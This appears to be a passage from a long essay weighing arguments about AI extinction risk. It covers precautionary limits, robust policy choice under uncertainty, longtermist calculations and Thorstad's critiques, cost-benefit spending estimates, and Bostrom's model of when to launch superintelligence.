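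This reply uses the numbers that Narayanan and Kapoor consider worthless, but it can hold even if they are inaccurate. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 1 in 20,000 a year, roughly 500 times Price's limit if we apply that limit to each year. Even if their estimate were 100 times too high, AI would still be too dangerous to ignore. To put the risk below the limit, a sceptic would need good grounds for a very low number, but if the reliability objection is right, nobody has good grounds for any number.

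*Challenger* supports Price's argument better than AI does, though. The engineers knew which part would fail and why, and they had a forecast of the temperature that would cause it. Price acknowledges that they had designed the system themselves, while nobody has built AGI. The engineers also had an easy remedy, which was to wait for warmer weather. And we remember Boisjoly because he was right, when we would be much less likely to remember an engineer whose warning delayed a launch that would have gone well.

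The aviation comparison is also hard to use as a safety test. The aviation risk is per flight, but Price doesn't say whether his limit applies to each new model, each year or the whole development of AI. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in 10 million attempts takes about 30 million attempts without a failure. Airlines make that many flights in under a year, but nobody could test a superintelligence that way. If Price's limit were a condition for going ahead, it would therefore rule out building one, however careful the company was.

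### When acting is dangerous too

Price's principle covers when we may ignore a danger, but not how much we should give up to avoid it. If the only remedy for the O-rings had been to cancel the shuttle programme, Boisjoly's memo would still have justified urgent tests, but NASA would have needed more evidence before cancelling. Similarly, even a very uncertain risk of extinction can justify paying researchers to study AI models, because that is cheap and a government can stop if they find nothing. A worldwide ban would need more evidence, because it would affect billions of people and could delay medical treatments that would save many of them.

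A ban might also cause a catastrophe. Countries could go to war over whether one of them was secretly breaking it, or the most careful developers might obey it while others continued. In that case, both banning and not banning carry a risk of catastrophe, and Price's low bar for taking such a risk seriously applies to both.

Suppose a worldwide pause would lower the chance of extinction by 1 percentage point but add 5 points to the chance of a war that kills a tenth of humanity. On average, it would prevent 82 million deaths from extinction and cause 41 million from war, so it would be worth it. If it lowered the chance of extinction by only 0.4 points, it would prevent about 33 million deaths and do more harm than good. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones well enough to say whether a pause would save lives overall. Applying the principle means considering both dangers,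 and comparing them requires the estimates we hoped to do without.

Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on people who want to restrict AI, while Price places it on people who want to dismiss the danger. Both can be right, because it takes more evidence to justify forcing people to stop than to justify paying attention. They conflict over measures in between, such as compulsory safety tests that delay a model by two months. Medicine is a better guide to these measures than a criminal court. Governments require drug companies to show that a new medicine is safe enough before they sell it, and this doesn't imply that the companies have done anything wrong. The requirement limits their freedom, but selling an untested drug puts other people at risk without their agreement, which also needs justifying.

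### Deciding without agreed numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that suit a range of estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk from AI is negligible. This is a sensible starting point, but it rules out any policy that wouldn't be worthwhile if the lowest estimate were correct. Fire insurance would fail the same test, because it's a waste of money if your house can't burn. The reader who asked about uncertainty thought governments should also check that their policies are good enough if the risk is high. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* similarly rejects labeling some risks speculative and giving them low priority.

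There are several ways to compare policies without first agreeing on a probability. Suppose the government doesn't know whether the chance of extinction is 0.1% or 10%, and that its extinction programme would remove a hundred-thousandth of it. It adds a third option, disease surveillance, which would save 600 people from ordinary outbreaks and also lower the chance of extinction by half as much as the extinction programme. The average number of lives saved would be:

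| Programme | If the risk is 0.1% | If the risk is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Certain rescue | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Extinction programme | 82 | 8,200 |
| Disease surveillance | 641 | 4,700 |

A government that wants the best result in the worst case would choose the certain rescue, which saves 1,000 people either way. A government that wants to avoid the largest possible regret would choose the extinction programme, which at worst would save 918 fewer people than the best option, while the certain rescue could save 7,200 fewer. A government that insists on saving at least 500 people whatever the risk, and then wants to save as many as possible if the risk turns out to be high, would choose surveillance. Leaving out the probability turns a disagreement about odds into one about how much caution the government owes people, which it can at least debate openly.

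*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to governments. It cites the UK's pandemic planning as an example of how predictions can fail. Pandemic influenza was at the top of the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the country had not prepared for a disease that people could spread without symptoms, as they did with Covid-19. The UK's national security assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and risks below 1 in 100,000 a year. A risk of human extinction at that limit would still mean 82,000 expected deaths a year worldwide.

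Mengesha and colleagues collect very different scenarios, covering loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. They ask what a government would need to be able to do in each, rather than ranking the dangers by likelihood. They then compare several rules for choosing what to prepare. One favours abilities that help in many scenarios without causing much harm, another favours abilities that nothing else could replace, and another is based only on the very worst cases.

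In a pilot, most of the rules produced similar rankings. The abilities to mobilise government institutions and to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top almost every time. If this result held up, a government could start preparing before settling how likely the dangers were or how cautious to be. But the team rated only 13 of 65 abilities, with at most two raters for each, and describes the rankings as tentative. The rules also overlap, since most of them accept any ability that is at least moderately effective. Under the one rule that accepted only decisive abilities, containing AI systems already in use ranked first, helping in 32% of scenarios, while mobilising government institutions helped in only 4%.

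Some measures, such as pandemic surveillance, would be worthwhile whatever AI's share of the danger. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, points out that if a lethal engineered virus is possible, someone might eventually make it without AI, and AI would only make that happen sooner. He makes a similar case for nuclear disarmament. He is right about those two threats, but these measures would do much less against an AI system that gained control without using either kind of weapon.

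People with opposite expectations about AI also agree on some measures. The *AI 2027* forecasters expect AI to transform the world within a decade, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect more ordinary change. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), both groups support keeping AI from controlling critical systems on its own, requiring developers to be more open, having independent auditors check them, helping governments keep track of the technology, and preventing AI from improving itself without anyone monitoring it.

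A long worldwide pause isn't on that list, because it is hard to justify if the risk is low. For measures like this, governments could agree in advance on what would make them act. Mengesha and colleagues discuss "if-then commitments", in which a company or state promises a particular response if AI reaches a particular dangerous ability. These commitments don't require predicting when that will happen, but someone still has to decide which abilities are dangerous enough. AI companies have already made such commitments voluntarily, but their thresholds differ and outsiders have no reliable way to check whether a model has crossed one. Mengesha and colleagues therefore want governments to be able to verify the thresholds and enforce the response, since a company worried about its rivals has a strong reason to decide that its own model hasn't crossed a threshold.

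## Whether future generations tip the balance

The calculations so far have counted at most the 8.2 billion people alive today. Longtermists, who hold that positively influencing the far future is a key moral priority, think this leaves out nearly everyone with something at stake. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everybody. With today's population, the second war would kill another 82 million people, or about 1% more. Parfit thought it would be many times worse, because nobody would be left to have descendants.

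### How the stakes grow

In *Astronomical Waste*, Nick Bostrom (2003) estimated how many future people could live in the supercluster of galaxies that contains our own. If each of its roughly 10 trillion stars supported 10 billion people, every second's delay in settling it would mean losing more than 10 trillion possible lives.

Bostrom concluded from this that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so any delay we could realistically cause would use up a tiny fraction of the time available, whereas extinction would lose all of it. Since one per cent of a billion years is 10 million years, lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of at least 10 million years, provided the future lives would be worth living.

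Nick Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* includes a calculation that doesn't assume space travel. If a billion people live on Earth at any one time for the next billion years, and each lives for 100 years, there will be 10 quadrillion future lives. Lowering the chance of losing them by a millionth of one percentage point saves 100 million lives on average. If we count only people alive now, the same reduction saves 82 lives on average.

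In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) compare this kind of work with the best ways of helping people today. They argue that in the most important decisions we face, such as how a society spends its money or which career a person chooses, the options that are close to best overall are also close to best for the far future, meaning everything from about 100 years onwards. They also argue that these options do much more good in the far future than in the near future.

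They compare AI spending with mosquito nets, which save a life for about $4,000. They assume at least a 0.1% chance this century of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction, and suppose that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent 1% of those catastrophes. That spending would reduce the risk by the 1 in 100,000 mentioned earlier, or by one in a trillion for every $100. If 10 billion people live in each century for the next million years, there will be 100 trillion future people, and $100 spent on AI would save 100 of them on average. The same $100 would save a fortieth of a life if spent on nets, so AI spending would do 4,000 times as much good.

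That is Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate of the future population. Their main estimate is a trillion trillion, which comes mostly from small chances that people settle other planets or that conscious beings run on computers. Relying on those chances raises the worry about Pascal's mugging, so they also give the lowest estimate. But on that estimate, bed nets save more lives per dollar than either pandemic preparedness or the search for the remaining large asteroids. Only AI spending clearly saves more than nets, and they acknowledge that they have no hard quantitative evidence of how well it works.

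### Why a dangerous world has less future to save

Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that, contrary to what most people would expect, a higher risk of extinction often doesn't make prevention more valuable, because a world with high risks in every century probably doesn't have a long future to protect.

In his simplest model, every century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. Let W be the expected value of the future at the start of a century. Humanity has a 1 − r chance of getting through that century, and if it does, it gains v and then faces the same prospects again:

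W = (1 − r)(v + W), which rearranges to v + W = v/r.

Getting through this century is therefore worth v/r. If we cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, we raise the chance of getting through by fr. The value of doing so is

fr × v/r = fv.

Halving this century's risk is worth the same whether the risk is high or low. At a risk of 20% per century, getting through this one is worth five centuries of human life, and halving this century's risk makes that 10 percentage points more likely, which is worth half a century. At a risk of 2%, getting through is worth 50 centuries, but halving the risk makes that only one percentage point more likely, which is again worth half a century. Even removing this century's risk completely would be worth just one century.

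Comparing cuts of the same number of percentage points weakens the pessimist's case further. A pessimist might ask for this comparison because halving a 20% risk is harder than halving a 2% risk, but a one-point cut is worth only a twentieth of a century when the risk is 20%, compared with half a century when it is 2%.

The model greatly changes Greaves and MacAskill's result. With 10 billion lives per century and a 20% risk in each, getting through this century is worth 50 billion lives rather than 100 trillion. Their $1 billion would then save 500,000 lives on average, at $2,000 each. Saving a life with nets costs twice that, so the money would save twice as many lives as it would if spent on nets, rather than 4,000 times as many. If it prevented less than half as many catastrophes as they suppose, nets would do more good.

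Thorstad also considers futures that get better over time. If the value of each century grew with the square of the number of centuries from now, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth 4.5 present centuries at a 20% risk, but almost 50,000 at a 0.2% risk. So growth can make prevention enormously valuable, but mainly for people who think the risk is low. Assuming that we can reduce the risk permanently doesn't add much value for people who think it is high. In the model without growth, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth in every future century would be worth five-ninths of a century.

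*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) reaches the related conclusion that a greater danger of extinction makes people discount the future more, which weakens their incentive to prevent extinction. It proposes binding international agreements to compensate for this impatience. Thorstad's claim is more unsettling for longtermists because it concerns the value of prevention itself, not people's willingness to pursue it.

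### Three alleged mistakes

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies similar reasoning to well-known longtermist calculations.

He accuses Bostrom of confusing the risk over the whole future with the risk in a single century. Bostrom gets his 100 million lives by multiplying a chance of one in 100 million by the number of people who could live on Earth in the next billion years. But to have that chance of lasting a billion years, or 10 million centuries, humanity would have to keep the risk in every century below about 1.8 in a million. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15% to 20%, which is around 100,000 times higher. A reduction in the risk over the whole future that looks tiny therefore requires an enormous improvement in safety. Almost all of that improvement would depend on people who don't exist yet, and a few reckless generations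 could undo it.

The next alleged mistake is to ignore background risk, the chance that something else destroys humanity after we have prevented one disaster. In 2017 Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the benefit of spending $250 billion to cut the risk of extinction from biological threats by 1%. In one of their models, the money bought a year of human life for between $18 and $50, compared with about $100 through the best health charities. This assumed that humanity would otherwise last a million years. When Thorstad added a total risk of 20% per century, the cost rose to between $7,100 and $20,000. When he also assumed that the money would reduce the biological risk only in this century, it rose to between $35,000 and $100,000.

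Thorstad's last complaint is that longtermists estimate how many people the Earth or the galaxy could support instead of how many will be born. Women now have about 2.3 children on average, down from more than five in 1965, and most demographers expect the world's population to peak this century and then shrink. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculated that if fertility settles at 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever live, whereas MacAskill has written of a future with 50 quadrillion. If we count 25 billion future people along with those alive today, Greaves and MacAskill's $1 billion would save about 330,000 lives at roughly $3,000 each, not much less than the cost of saving them with nets.

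Nobody can forecast birth rates for the next thousand years, as Thorstad acknowledges. They might recover if groups that have large families come to make up most of the population, or if technology makes children much easier to raise. He replies that fertility is falling quickly even in the groups where it is highest, and that washing machines and disposable nappies didn't stop the decline. Both are good reasons to doubt a rapid recovery, but they are weaker evidence about birth rates in the year 4000.

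"Mistakes" is a strong word here, because the multiplication in the longtermist calculations is correct. The disagreement is about how dangerous later centuries will be and how many people will live in them. But these inputs can change the answer by a factor of thousands, and the best-known calculations often leave them out.

### Whether the danger will pass

Longtermists answer much of this by arguing that the risk won't stay the same. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that civilisations go through a "time of perils" between becoming able to destroy themselves and learning to control that ability. If we are in such a period and it ends soon, surviving it would give humanity a very long and safe future.

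Thorstad agrees that this would restore the longtermist conclusion if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. He calculated the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, under various assumptions. The figures are in centuries of human life:

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
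|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 centuries | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| 20 centuries | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

He illustrates the difference with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger ends after the weekend, she should spend a lot on staying alive, because she has a good chance of a long life afterwards. If it lasts all year, she is almost certain to die whatever she does, and would do better to enjoy the days she has.

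Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wise enough to end the danger. Thorstad finds this too vague, and doubts that familiar improvements, such as uniting the world's countries, would be enough. A united world would care more about protecting everyone than separate countries do. But India and China each already have more than 15% of the world's people, so unification would multiply the number of people their governments want to protect by less than seven, while the pessimist needs risk to fall by a far larger factor.

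Leopold Aschenbrenner argues on economic grounds that as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. Thorstad thinks this is among the best arguments for the time of perils, but objects that in Aschenbrenner's model the danger comes from consumption, while most pessimists worry about new technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a machine that can push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. And the model describes what societies would do if they allocated their resources optimally, but pessimists usually complain that they don't.

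Settling other planets would help against asteroids and supervolcanoes. But Ord estimated the existential risk from all natural causes at 1 in 10,000 over a century, compared with a total of 1 in 6. Thorstad thinks a superintelligence able to take over the Earth could probably also deal with a few colonists on Mars.

Thorstad leaves out the reason that matters most to many people who worry about AI. They think a superintelligence with good goals could manage the other dangers and end the time of perils. He says in a footnote that this raises too many questions for one paper. This is a large gap, because someone who thinks AI causes most of this century's risk may also think that getting AI right would remove most of the risk in later centuries. That would require far more than an AI that doesn't kill us, because the AI would also have to protect us from other dangers.

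Longtermists can also reply that they don't need to be confident that the risk will fall. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) objects in the post *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* that Thorstad's conclusion holds only if there is almost no chance that the risk will ever fall close to zero. Thorstad's own figures show how much a small chance matters. If we are 99% sure that the risk will stay at 20% forever, but see a 1% chance that it will fall to 0.01% after two dangerous centuries, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 1.7 centuries. That is 17 times as much as if we ruled out the safer future. If the later risk in that future were one in a million, the same cut would be worth about 160 centuries.

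A reader of the forum post *existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* made a similar point about Thorstad's most optimistic column. An independent risk of 0.01% in every century still leaves practically no chance of surviving for 10 billion years, and the reader found it absurd to be so certain that humanity won't last that long.

Thorstad can fairly ask where the 1% comes from, as he did when Yetter-Chappell used the same figure, but justifying a chance of one in a million would also take a lot of evidence. He has shown that people who think extinction is likely can't claim that preventing it has astronomical value without also defending a hopeful view of what comes afterwards, but he hasn't shown that the hopeful view is false.

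### Whether we owe anything to possible people

Other critics would reject the longtermist conclusion even if the numbers were right. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. People who never exist don't miss anything, so failing to create them wrongs nobody, and extinction is bad because of what it does to those who die.

Bostrom considered this view in 2003. He estimated that sudden extinction would take an average of about 40 years from each of the 6 billion people then alive, a loss he placed on roughly the same scale as poverty, hunger and disease. He concluded that someone with this view should see preventing extinction as "a very important but not completely dominating concern". He added that they have more reason than other utilitarians to want rapid technological progress, because people alive today can benefit from a cure for ageing only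 if it arrives before they die. The view therefore removes the largest number from the case for caution, the count of possible future lives, and also makes delay more harmful.

Greaves and MacAskill reply that any plausible moral view must take into account people who don't exist yet. Most of the expected damage from climate change will fall on them. Climate policy also changes who they will be, because it affects which couples meet and when they have children. If we could ignore everyone whose existence depends on our choice, the harm to those people would give us no reason to cut emissions.

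This is a good argument for leaving future people a decent world, but a weaker one for making sure there are any. Someone can think it wrong to poison a house that a family will move into next year without thinking it wrong to leave the house empty. Greaves and MacAskill accept that the value of preventing extinction depends on disputed views about this. They turn instead to futures in which a superintelligence, or a dictator who controls one, rules a huge population for as long as civilisation lasts. Those people would exist either way, and we would be improving their lives. That may save longtermism, but the argument then concerns a different disaster from human extinction.

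Extinction could still do more harm than the deaths alone. It would end every culture, language and science, and cut short projects that living people care about. These losses could matter even if no one has a duty to create future people, though it is hard to say how many lives they are worth.

### Whether living people come first

Many people think we owe more to people alive now, just as we owe more to our own children than to strangers. The strength of this objection depends on how many people are still to come. Someone who cared 1,000 times as much about each living person as about each future one would still give 100 trillion future people about 12 times as much weight as everyone now alive. If only 30 billion people are still to come, caring four times as much about each living person would be enough to give the living more weight overall.

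Economists often discount future benefits by a fixed percentage each year. At 1% a year, a death 500 years from now counts for less than a hundredth of a death today, and Greaves and MacAskill admit that even a modest rate would defeat their argument. They reject discounting, as most moral philosophers do, because the date of someone's death doesn't seem to affect how bad it is. But Thorstad points out in *High risk, low reward* that critics may not need to discount. If the risk of extinction is 20% per century, there is only about an 11% chance that anyone will be alive in 1,000 years, so benefits that far away are already worth much less in expectation.

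Someone could also agree that helping the far future would do the most good but deny that we have to do it. Greaves and MacAskill answer that ordinary freedoms give way when enough is at stake, as they do in wartime. They don't think this would justify atrocities, and they allow that some rights may hold whatever the consequences. The police therefore couldn't excuse the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams by pointing to future generations.

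A related objection is that tiny benefits to huge numbers of people shouldn't together outweigh a large benefit to one person. Greaves and MacAskill reply that we often have a duty to act even when the expected benefit to any particular person is tiny, for example by fighting in a just war or reducing our carbon emissions. They concede in a footnote that none of their examples involves giving up a chance to save many identified people. This concession is important when considering present harms, because some of the victims are identified people.

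### Whether we can foresee the effects

Greaves and MacAskill imagine people in the Middle Ages who wanted to help the far future. They might have tried to spread Christianity by force, when the best thing they could have done was help science develop sooner. We may be just as wrong about what our descendants will need.

Nobody can trace all the effects of even a trivial choice, such as which day to go shopping, but Greaves and MacAskill argue that unknown effects of that kind are as likely to be good as bad, so they cancel out when we compare options. AI safety research is different because it has a purpose, and they think it would be too pessimistic to say that it is no more likely to succeed than to backfire. They may be right, but the expected benefit depends on how much more likely success is. In the earlier example of the extinction programme, a 45% chance of making things worse removed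 nine-tenths of the expected benefit.

Thorstad also worries that if the leading calculations omitted three factors that each changed the result enormously, they have probably omitted others. This counts against his own corrections too, since another omitted factor could raise the value again. Greaves and MacAskill list our ignorance of distant effects among the weakest points in their case, along with the cost-effectiveness figures and the reliance on small probabilities.

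### What follows if longtermism is false

The fear that AI will kill everyone within a decade doesn't depend on longtermism, because the deaths of people alive now are as bad on a person-affecting view as on any other. Thorstad accepts that some work on existential risk may be so cost-effective that its benefits to living people alone justify it.

Without longtermism, it is no longer true that almost any reduction in extinction risk beats almost anything else we could do. Reducing the risk by Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point would save an expected 82 people, not 100 million, and a good health programme could easily do better. People who want AI risk to come first then have to show that their work reduces it by enough to compete.

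The case for longtermism also depends on claims about AI risk, since many longtermists regard AI as the leading source of existential risk this century. In Thorstad's view, doubts about whether AI would seek catastrophic power therefore weaken the case for longtermism and make work on poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive.

Rejecting longtermism would also change how AI compares with other catastrophes. For a longtermist, the 82 million survivors of Parfit's war make an enormous difference, so a threat that could kill everyone deserves far more attention than one that would leave some people to rebuild. If only people alive today count, the war that leaves survivors is almost as bad as the one that leaves none. Nuclear wars and pandemics that stop short of extinction then matter nearly as much as a superintelligence that kills everyone, and AI loses much of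 the priority it gets from being the most likely of these threats to cause extinction.

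## What the sums say when only people alive today are counted

Governments have a method for deciding how much to spend on protecting living people, and it doesn't depend on how much future generations matter. Some researchers have used it to argue that countries should spend far more on preventing catastrophes. Similar sums can support building AI quickly, because people are dying now of diseases that a superintelligence might cure.

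### What removing a small risk is worth

The method starts from the value of a statistical life, which is the sum a society is willing to pay for small risk reductions that together save one expected life. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer would die, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. Economists estimate these amounts by asking people, or from what people pay for smoke alarms and the extra they earn in dangerous jobs. In 2021 the US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

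At $10 million a life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth

0.01 × $10,000,000 = $100,000

to each person. That is more than the United States produces per person in a year, which is about $85,000. But it is a single sum for protecting the whole of someone's remaining life, so people could spread the cost over a decade or two.

This applies the figures to risks very different from the ones they came from. A 1% chance of dying is 100 times the risk in the example, and few people could find $100,000. The American judge Richard Posner thought that the price people put on a risk isn't proportional to its size, and that they might ask for nothing to bear a minuscule one. When he considered the remote chance that a particle accelerator would destroy the planet, he therefore valued each life at only $50,000, which still came to $600 trillion for everyone. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article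 about attempts to stop such an accelerator, objects that it makes no sense to scale up one person's figure like this. When people put a price on a small risk to themselves, they assume that their families and everyone else will carry on. They might pay more to prevent the death of everyone, but we can't work out how much more from wages in dangerous jobs.

### A $400 billion package

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley use the method to argue that the United States spends far too little on prevention. They are sympathetic to longtermism but think no democratic government could ask voters for extreme sacrifices on behalf of people who may never exist. So they try to show that the interests of living Americans are enough to justify spending more.

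They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use Toby Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war to calculate a 17% chance of one in the next century, or about 1.85% in the next decade. On these figures, an American would have roughly a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

They propose measures costing less than $400 billion over the decade, including prototype vaccines, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They assume that these would lower the chance of a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The rest is arithmetic:

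- A catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of all people, so the package lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
- Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
- At $7 million each, the bottom of the department's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounting by 7% a year for ten years, in case the benefit comes only at the end, leaves $646 billion.
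- About 80% of that, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive.

The package passes the cost-benefit test, even though Shulman and Thornley chose most of these inputs to make passing harder. They think a fall in risk of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that figure, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

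The weak point is the assumption that the package would lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine an enormous number of worlds like ours, and judge that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. That makes the assumption easier to picture but adds no evidence for it. With their cautious inputs, the package would cost living Americans more than it was worth to them if it lowered the risk by less than about 0.08 points. Ord's 10% estimate for AI also includes futures in which humanity loses its long-term prospects but most people survive, so counting all of it as a risk of death is too pessimistic.

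Of the roughly $320 billion that Shulman and Thornley itemise in their package, about $300 billion is for biological threats and at most $10 billion is for AI, so their result is mainly an argument for preparing for pandemics. But with the cautious inputs, even $10 billion of AI work would be worthwhile for living Americans if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe by only about 0.002 percentage points, or 1 in 50,000.

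### How much to spend on AI alone

The Stanford economist Charles Jones begins *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025) by comparing AI with Covid-19. Faced with a disease that had a mortality risk of about 0.3%, Americans cut back economic activity and gave up nearly 4% of their gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year). Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large.

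In his baseline case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in about ten years' time. No amount of spending can remove more than half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones gives future generations no weight. He calculates that the country should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would bring the risk down to 0.67%. He then changes one assumption at a time:

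| Change to the baseline | Best spending, as a share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. On average, the best level of spending was 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs but zero in a third of them, typically because the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it.

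These percentages, from the March 2025 version of the paper, look much too high on Jones's own figures. He calculates that people in the baseline case would pay at most 60% of one year's GDP to remove all the removable risk. Spending 15.8% a year for ten years adds up to 158% of a year's GDP and removes only two-thirds of that risk. The figures conflict because his formula includes the benefit of ten years of safety work but the cost of only one. With all ten years of spending included, the best amount in the baseline case is zero. A simpler calculation gives the same answer. Spending a year's GDP, about $85,000 a person, would lower the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth only $25,000 at $10 million a life.

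AI safety may still be a good investment, because Jones's baseline also makes a very pessimistic assumption about how much spending reduces risk. Shulman and Thornley assume that each dollar reduces risk about 20 times as much as Jones does. With their assumption, the corrected formula gives an optimal spending level of about 1.5% of GDP a year, or more than $400 billion. The best amount therefore ranges from nothing to one of the largest programmes in the federal budget, depending on how well the spending works, and neither assumption about its effectiveness is based on a measurement.

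### When faster growth is worth a risk of extinction

Spending on safety needn't delay AI, but a pause would. The AI Futures Project thinks Amodei's six-week training delay postponed dangerous capabilities by 2 to 3 days. About 170,000 people die every day, so the delay could have led to at most about half a million deaths, and only if the postponed AI would have ended death immediately.

In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) supposes that AI would raise economic growth to 10% a year but carry a one-time chance of killing everyone, and asks how large a risk people should accept. His answer depends mostly on how fast extra income loses its value as people get richer.

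If every doubling of income improves a person's life by the same amount, growth never stops being worth having, and people should accept about a 1 in 3 chance of extinction. If each doubling is instead worth half as much as the one before, all the later doublings together are worth no more than the first, so even unlimited wealth can't make up for a large risk of losing everything. On this assumption, or a more cautious one, the acceptable risk falls to 2% or less. Jones finds that it stays low even if AI makes incomes explode, because someone who already has three televisions gains less from a fourth than from extra years of life.

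Medicine changes the result so much because it can supply those years. If AI also halved death rates, even Jones's cautious people should accept a 25% risk of extinction. In slides from 2025, Jones explains that a person may die from cancer or from AI, and that only the total risk matters. That is reasonable for someone thinking only about their own survival, but most people would notice that someone who dies of cancer usually leaves family or friends behind, while extinction would leave no one.

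*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) examined the same trade-off and found that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who valued their own survival should gamble even more. In *The AI Dilemma*, Tom Houlden extended Jones's model to pauses. In August 2025 he reported an error in his code, and the corrected version showed that some pauses were worthwhile after all.

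### Bostrom's surgery

Nick Bostrom makes the most detailed case for speed, although his earlier papers argued that a delay of millions of years would be worth it for a slightly safer future. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) sets future generations aside and asks what is best for people who already exist. He thinks building superintelligence is more like risky heart surgery than Russian roulette, to which people often compare it. The patient will die before long without surgery, may die on the operating table, and could live for many more years if it succeeds.

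His simplest calculation compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If a friendly superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, the yearly chance of death would be about 0.07%, and people would live for about another 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises average remaining life when

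(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%.

At a 96% risk, the average remaining life is 56 years, up from 40, even though everybody dies on the first day in 96 out of 100 such worlds. Bostrom knows that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. In later versions of the model, he gives extra years less value as lives get longer and discounts distant years.

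The 97% also depends on the 1,400-year figure. That figure is a guess about future medicine, because nobody has evidence of how much longer a superintelligence could make people live. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. If it added two years, the limit would be just under 5%.

### How long to wait

Launching now and never launching aren't the only choices. Safety researchers may lower the risk while everyone waits, so Bostrom looks for the date that gives living people the most remaining years on average. These are some of his results, from the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he posted on a discussion forum:

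| Yearly fall in the remaining risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 13.8 years |
| 50% | Wait 7 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.6 years |
| 90% | Wait 8 months | Wait 1.3 years | Wait 1.7 years | Wait 1.9 years |

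Waiting is worthwhile as long as the drop in risk over another year outweighs the deaths during it. If the risk from launching is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting a year lowers it by 2 percentage points. In Bostrom's model, 2.5% of people die during that year, and four-fifths of them would have survived an immediate launch, so the loss is also 2 points. The gain and the loss are nearly equal, so the best delay is 8 months. Launching early is better when safety progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because researchers soon finish most of the work.

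The 2.5% annual death rate is a serious flaw. Bostrom gives everyone the same 1 in 40 chance of dying each year so that they live another 40 years on average, but most people die when they are old. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.76% of the people alive, which is less than a third of the rate in his model. That rate will rise as today's population ages, perhaps to 0.9% in ten years. Using 0.9% in Bostrom's formula increases the best delay in the same example from 8 months to nearly ten years.

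A rougher calculation shows why his model favors launching superintelligence too soon. Even if superintelligence would end all deaths on the day it arrived, about 62 million people would die during a one-year delay. If that delay lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.76 percentage points, it would save more people than that in expectation.

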